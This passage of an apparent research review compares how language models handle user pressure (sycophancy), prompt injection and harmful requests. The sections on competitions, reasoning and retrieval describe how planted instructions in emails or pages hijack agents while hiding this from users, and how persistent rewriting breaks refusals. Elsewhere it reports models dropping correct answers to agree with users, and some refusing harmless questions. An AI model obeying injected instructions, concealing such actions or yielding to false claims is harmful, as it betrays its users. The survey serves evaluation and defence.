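Repeated pressure can make a model abandon an answer it has already given. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) examined whether the model can still give the right answer afterwards. They used only facts that a model got right when asked in two wordings. A scripted user then contradicted the model, asserted a wrong answer confidently, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. As soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and made copies with different parts of the history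 removed. Each copy ended with the same question and an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard earlier claims.

Llama 3.2 3B gave these results for 46 saved conversations:

| History before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
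| None | 41 |

The model could still produce at least 42 of the 46 facts, so the conversation had suppressed its knowledge without erasing it. A model that fails to recover may also hedge or abstain rather than repeat the falsehood. In an earlier run with five models, 36 of 126 responses after the full conversation hedged or abstained, and 20 endorsed the false answer.

The gap between the full and neutral histories was statistically significant only for Llama. The models also differed greatly in how often they returned to the right answer. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 3B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters both accepted false claims about more than 90% of the facts they knew. With the conversation left intact, DeepSeek then returned to the right answer in all 62 cases, but Llama did so in only 24 of 300.

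An obvious remedy is to ask the question again in a new conversation. Dutta and colleagues did this whenever a model changed its answer, and kept the new answer only if two wordings of the question agreed. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction was true, correct answers also fell, from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversation didn't include the correction. At the rail company, a passenger who rightly said that her platform had changed would still get a wrong answer.

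### Whether better-informed models yield less

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, measured accuracy and sycophancy in 22 models by asking 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a supposed expert confidently endorsing a wrong option.

| Model | Right without the claim | Adopted the expert's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 40% |
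| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 94% |

The strongest models mostly adopted the fewest wrong answers. GPT-5 adopted 4%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted at most 11%. GPT-4 is a clear exception. It was slightly more accurate than the larger Gemma model before pressure, but its accuracy then fell from 72% to 18%, a loss of about three-quarters of its correct answers. The last column also includes questions that a model got wrong without pressure, which makes less accurate models look more sycophantic than they are.

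Celebi and colleagues conclude that models comply most with false claims where they are least certain. Their example is international law, where compliance was 94%, but accuracy was 85%, so the models don't seem to have lacked knowledge of the subject.

The models Dutta and colleagues ran on their own computers show no dependable relationship between knowing facts and resisting false claims either. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 9B knew about the same share of 1,500 facts (20.9% and 19.1%), but Llama gave in on 95.8% of those it knew and Qwen on 55.4%. Across all eight models, the correlation between knowing facts and giving in is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. Six larger models the team accessed online gave in on only 4–22% of the facts they knew, though on a different set of questions.

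As with false documents, testing each model only on facts it knows gives better-informed models harder questions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and every model gave in less often on the questions that all five knew. Dutta and colleagues compared three Qwen 3.5 models more fairly by using 78 facts that all three knew. The 9-billion-parameter model gave in 45 percentage points less often than the 2-billion-parameter model. However, Wang and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were easier to mislead with false documents, so better resistance to users evidently doesn't guarantee better resistance to documents.

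Accuracy gave no such protection in *CausalT5k* (2026), which tests reasoning about cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first got 96.7% of the questions right but abandoned 75.2% of those answers under pressure. The much weaker GPT-3.5 got 61.8% right and abandoned 20.7% of those answers. In PARROT, the same Claude model adopted at most 11% of the wrong expert claims. The tasks differ, and PARROT presented the false claim with the question, whereas *CausalT5k* applied pressure after the model had answered.

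### Weak knowledge or training to agree

One explanation for sycophancy is that pressure overturns weakly held answers first. Another is that training to be agreeable overrides even firm knowledge. To tell them apart, researchers measure how firmly a model holds an answer. If it gives the right answer a probability *p*<sub>right</sub> and the user's wrong answer *p*<sub>wrong</sub>, its lead is

$$\text{lead}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

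A user's false claim reduces the right answer's lead over the wrong one, measured as the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. If this reduction, called the push, is larger than the lead, the wrong answer overtakes the right one. Suppose the push is 2 for each of two models. The first gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 5%, so it has a lead of 2.9 and keeps its answer. The second is less certain, with 60% and 20%, so its lead is only 1.1 and it switches to the wrong answer.

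De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found support for the first explanation when the false claim comes with the question. They tested 56 open-weight models on facts that each model had shown it knew. In matched pairs, post-training reduced the share of switched answers from 23.3% to 16.3%, mainly by increasing the models' leads. Their sensitivity to pressure relative to those larger leads did not clearly change. So training to be helpful did not make these models more sycophantic overall, although it made some small ones considerably worse.

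The form of the claim also mattered. Models switched answers 17% of the time when the user was very unsure, 47% when the user was very sure and 55% when the prompt cited an expert. Stating that the user was a professor had almost no effect if the prompt didn't endorse an answer.

Training has a different effect when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from before and after post-training. They made the same wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", either with the question or in reply to the model's answer. Post-trained models adopted it on 12–52% of known questions when it came with the question and on 61–100% when it came as a reply.

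When the suggestion was in the question, models rarely changed the fifth of their answers that they held most firmly. When it came as a reply, the OLMo 2 models gave up all of these answers, and the post-trained Mistral and Llama models gave up nearly all. Firm knowledge therefore offered little or no protection against a reply, which favors the second explanation.

Tests in which the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" support the same conclusion. Models without post-training mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version changed its answer more often than the model it came from, even at equal certainty.

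Models' tendency to flatter can't come only from training on people's preference for agreeable answers, which is the usual explanation. In the Tülu 3 models, the tendency was already strong after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. The post-trained Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when the user suggested an alternative, so training doesn't always remove the protection that certainty provides. These were small models answering with a single letter, without reasoning first.

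Dutta and colleagues found further signs of deference in small models. After the models had adopted a falsehood, they answered correctly in 108 of 115 cases when the user gave a true correction without evidence. When the user made a false correction instead, only 24 of 115 answers were right, even though the same message included verified evidence for the true answer. The user's claim seems to have influenced the models more than the evidence did.

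Both explanations have some support in frontier models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven of them to judge 240 moral situations and then had a user disagree. In ten of the models, a mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often where the model had been undecided than where it had given the same verdict 21 times. But undecided cases were few, and in the three models most swayed by opinions, about half of the total effect came from cases where the model had seemed certain.

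These were moral judgments, so a change of answer wasn't necessarily an error. The models most swayed by an opposing opinion were not generally those most swayed by a challenge that offered no alternative. If the rail company's engineers test an assistant with only one kind of disagreement, they could easily choose a model that gives in to the other.

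## Whether factual models resist injected instructions and harmful requests

When a passenger insists on a false refund rule, the assistant can check the rule. But if she submits a refund request containing an instruction to approve it without looking up how late her train was, the instruction contains no false statement to catch. The assistant should follow the same instruction if it comes from the company. The instruction is an attack only because of its source, which factual knowledge doesn't reveal.

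Factual knowledge could still help indirectly. A model that understands what a command does may refuse an obviously destructive one, and a model that has read widely about computer security may recognize an attack. But an attacker can ask for an action that looks like part of the task, such as approving a refund. When users make harmful requests, knowledge can reduce or increase the risk, because the knowledge of chemistry that lets a model recognize a dangerous question also makes its answer more dangerous if it complies.

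### Two public competitions

The most extensive evidence on injected instructions comes from competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, agents handled email and shopping, wrote code or operated a computer. The participant controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page and tried to make the agent do something that would harm its user. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's reply also gave the user no hint of what had happened.

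About 3.2% of the attempts worked, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and against Opus in 13 of them. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. Even a 0.5% success rate could be serious for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

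The team compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with capability giving fairly strong protection or none. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

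Capability and resistance rose together within the Claude family, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability, and Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, calls family "far more predictive". Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design. This probably gave its models little advantage during the competition, because participants saw only randomly assigned names.

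An earlier competition on the same platform had a similar result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Robustness had only a limited correlation with a model's size or capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, and presumably stored many more facts, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks also succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capabilities.

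That competition also allowed direct attacks, in which participants typed to the agent themselves. These succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks planted in outside data. The rail company's engineers should therefore worry at least as much about the emails and web pages their assistant reads as about what passengers type. The two competitions' overall success rates aren't comparable, because the earlier one counted sessions instead of single attempts and didn't generally require concealment.

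### Factual scores beside attack success

Six of the 13 models in the 2026 competition also have closed-book scores from the FACTS tests by Cheng and colleagues. The last column of the table counts the successful attacks that the organizers selected after the competition, up to nine for each model in each scenario. A model that people could break in only a few scenarios therefore contributed few attacks. The count roughly shows how the models between the two extremes compare.

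| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Attack success rate | Successful attacks selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 64.5% | 8.5% (highest of 13) | 344 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 63.6% | in between | 182 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 64.3% | in between | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 48.7% | in between | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 35.5% | 0.5% (lowest of 13) | 44 |
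| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 42.2% | 1.0% | 150 |

The model with the highest closed-book accuracy was the easiest to hijack, and the model that was hardest to hijack scored less than half as high. Across the six models, closed-book accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with the number of selected attacks, whereas the view that factual accuracy supports resistance predicts a negative correlation. Differences in how often the models declined to answer don't explain this result, since the correlation is still 0.74 when accuracy is measured only on attempted questions.

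The correlation across six models is too uncertain to show that knowledge makes models vulnerable. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.97, and it may reflect little more than differences between companies, since the two models with the lowest closed-book scores are both from Anthropic. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 make a better comparison. Their closed-book scores are within the margin of error of each other, but attackers succeeded twice as often against Sonnet, so Opus's greater resistance didn't come from knowing more facts of the kind FACTS tests.

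The models were also tested under different settings. The competition's organizers switched reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was still the most vulnerable. The FACTS score for Sonnet 4.5, however, is for a version that reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave of the competition, so participants had fewer chances to break it.

Training a model against injections doesn't guarantee that it will resist them either. The competition included Meta's SecAlign 70B, the Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained to ignore planted instructions. It accounted for 217 attacks in the selected set, about five times as many as Opus, even though it took part in fewer scenarios.

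Gemini 3 Pro is the main counterexample to the pattern in the table. It scored 76.4% on the closed-book test, 13 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it also resisted injections better. When the organizers reran all 2,679 selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the competition. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were selected because they had worked on it. But if we assume that all 344 worked again and leave them out, its rate is still about 37%. Google evidently improved both recall and resistance, although the model's score for keeping to supplied documents fell.

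Gemini 3 Pro was still vulnerable despite its improvement. In another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. A strong attack broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. That the actual figure was only 63% suggests that Opus resists almost every attempt in some situations and fails fairly quickly in others, a difference that an average rate per attempt doesn't show.

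### System cards from 2026

More recent models give a chance to look at factual and injection results for the same release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
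|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Opus 5 was much harder to hijack with injected instructions than Opus 4.8. Its net score on AA-Omniscience also rose, but so did its hallucination rate, meaning it was more likely to guess when it didn't know an answer. Anthropic describes its handling of harmful requests over several turns as in line with Opus 4.8's, though its answers were sometimes too long and detailed.

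Sonnet 5 changed more uniformly. Anthropic reports that it hallucinates less, is less sycophantic and resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports small setbacks in a few areas, including susceptibility to harmful standing instructions. Abilities that improve together like this can correlate across releases even if none depends on another.

Whether the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol, resists prompt injection better than the other versions depends on the attacks used to test them. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect injections succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against Terra (3.32%) or Luna (2.94%). On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Sol was more robust than the other versions.

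Newer models aren't always more robust, even against attacks their developer already knows about. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known injections, where 1 is perfect, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4.

A low injection rate also doesn't mean a model will refuse harmful requests from its user, particularly a persistent one. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 models on single harmful prompts and on longer conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best closed-book score on FACTS, so greater factual knowledge evidently didn't make that model resistant to persistent attacks. Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in the longer conversations than on single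 prompts.

### Whether reasoning for longer helps

Letting a model write out more reasoning before it answers teaches it no new facts. If the extra reasoning makes the model harder to attack, its resistance must depend partly on how it uses the information it already has. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested at OpenAI whether more reasoning has this effect. They varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against the attacks.

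One of their tests is a hostile version of SimpleQA. The model gets one of the benchmark's hard factual questions and a web page that contains the answer, but the team has planted instructions in the page to output a particular word instead. As the amount of reasoning grew, the success rate of these attacks fell to zero in most settings. Better recall can't explain the improvement, because the page supplied the answer in every case.

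More reasoning helped less against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. The team then tried the successful prompts at the other levels, and they worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

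Longer reasoning gave little protection when another model kept rewriting a harmful request until it got useful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Much of the information has both harmless and harmful uses, so answering may no longer break the rules once the attacker has removed any sign of bad intent. Reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar case, but it can't settle what the rule should be when the developer hasn't. The model must also be able to tell data from instructions, which the team lists as a separate requirement.

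The competitions provide weaker support for a benefit from reasoning. In 2025, switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and giving o3-mini more time had a negligible effect. In 2026, the selected attacks succeeded in 35% of attempts against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. That comparison probably understates the benefit, because some of the attacks were selected for having broken the reasoning version. Cisco found a far larger effect for jailbreaks over several turns, where turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate by 45 percentage points.

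These results may differ because reasoning helps mostly when a model can recognize the conflict by thinking about it. An instruction to output an irrelevant word in the middle of a factual question is plainly out of place. In the competition scenarios, the requested actions were close to the agent's task, and participants could keep revising their attacks. This explanation is only a guess, because no study here varied the kind of attack and the amount of reasoning together across many models.

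### Harmful requests and harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieval makes models safer. They used 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models, most released in 2023 or 2024. They asked each question with no documents, then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked highest. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe.

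Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe responses with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share of responses that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe responses in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Telling models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents, instead of the documents alone, made almost no difference.

An and colleagues examined three possible causes, the first being how safe the model was without documents. Models that were safer without documents mostly remained safer with them, and many of the questions that had produced unsafe answers without documents did so again with them. So a test without documents helps to rank models by safety, but it can badly underestimate how often they will respond unsafely when given documents.

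They then checked the documents themselves. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Models were much more likely to respond unsafely when they received one of these, but harmless documents also had an effect:

| Model | Unsafe with no documents | Unsafe with harmless documents | Unsafe with harmful documents | Correct on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 77.8% |
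| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 70.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 42.5% |

Harmful documents were rare, so 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses followed harmless documents. Even a single document could change a model's behavior, and adding more made unsafe responses more likely. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a page about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarizing sources because it consists mainly of plain questions.

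The third factor was how well a model could use documents, which the team measured with 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text. Gemma 7B got only 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, often on the grounds that the documents contained nothing relevant. Its rate of unsafe responses with retrieval was low largely because it was bad at using documents. A company that chose it for that low rate would also get an assistant that refused many passengers' harmless questions.

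Among the other ten models, though, those that used documents better tended to be safer, with a correlation of −0.60 between accuracy on the harmless questions and unsafe responses to harmless documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both. The correlation falls just short of statistical significance and may only reflect more thorough safety training in the larger models. Still, it counts against the idea that skill with documents must make a model less safe.

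Retrieval, however, made ready-made attacks less effective. The team used two automated methods to find jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3 8B without documents, but most of them failed when the team tried the same prompts with retrieval. Attacks developed with documents in the prompt did better, though they became less effective when the altered question caused the search program to return different passages. Documents can therefore make a model more likely to answer a plainly harmful question but less vulnerable to an attack designed for other conditions. The rail company can't use a published jailbreak rate for a model without retrieval as an estimate for its own assistant, because that rate could be too high or too low.

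### One deployed system tested on four abilities

Published tests rarely cover factual answers, false premises and harmful requests in the same working system. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, July 2026) covers all three. For this audit, the United Nations International Computing Centre and the Swiss university EPFL tested an assistant that uses Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, to answer questions from World Bank documents. The paper compares the assistant with GPT-5 connected to the same retrieval system.

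| Test | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses on HarmBench, official judge | 2.2% | 0% |
| Harmful responses on HarmBench, second judge | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Failed to refuse on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Declined off-topic questions | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Declined on-topic questions that the documents can't answer | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct on single facts from one document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
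| Correct on questions that mostly combine passages | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Corrected a neutrally worded false premise | 7.3% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did better than Apertus on every test in the table, as we would expect if the abilities rise together, but comparing two models can't show why. GPT-5 probably has an advantage in general ability and in every stage of training. Apertus's developers also deliberately left resistance to jailbreaks to whoever deploys the model, so part of the difference comes from a design decision.

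Apertus was 16 to 27 percentage points behind on factual correctness but about 50 behind on declining questions its documents didn't answer. When asked to name a character in a British sitcom, it correctly answered that the documents didn't mention one, then invented a name. Its factual errors often came from attaching real figures to the wrong countries, a mistake in reading rather than a gap in memory.

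The jailbreak figures depend heavily on the judge. HarmBench's official classifier failed on 47.5% of the Apertus responses because they were too long. The 2.2% figure comes from seven harmful responses to 320 prompts, which treats the unjudged responses as safe. Excluding those responses gives a rate of about 4%, and the second judge, which could read every response, put the rate at 12.8%. Dandapani and colleagues describe the official figure as an order of magnitude below the 31.9% published for Apertus on its own, but the improvement was probably much smaller. Still, the refusal filters that the UN computing centre had added may well explain why this system became safer with retrieval while most of the models that An and colleagues tested became less safe.

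The false-premise test is the hardest to interpret. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the auditors looked only at items that a system answered correctly when the question contained the true claim. On these, Apertus failed to correct the false version 53% of the time (15 items) and GPT-5 54% (24 items). GPT-5 without documents failed 74% of the time. But a question that states the true claim contains the answer, so a model could pass this check by repeating the claim without knowing the fact.

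The auditors also count any response that doesn't correct the premise as accepting it. In one of their examples, the user wrongly assumes that a fund finances two kinds of electrification. Apertus invented a meaning for the fund's initials and accepted the claim. GPT-5 replied that its documents didn't mention the fund. An institution should want that reply from an assistant meant to answer only from the institution's own documents.
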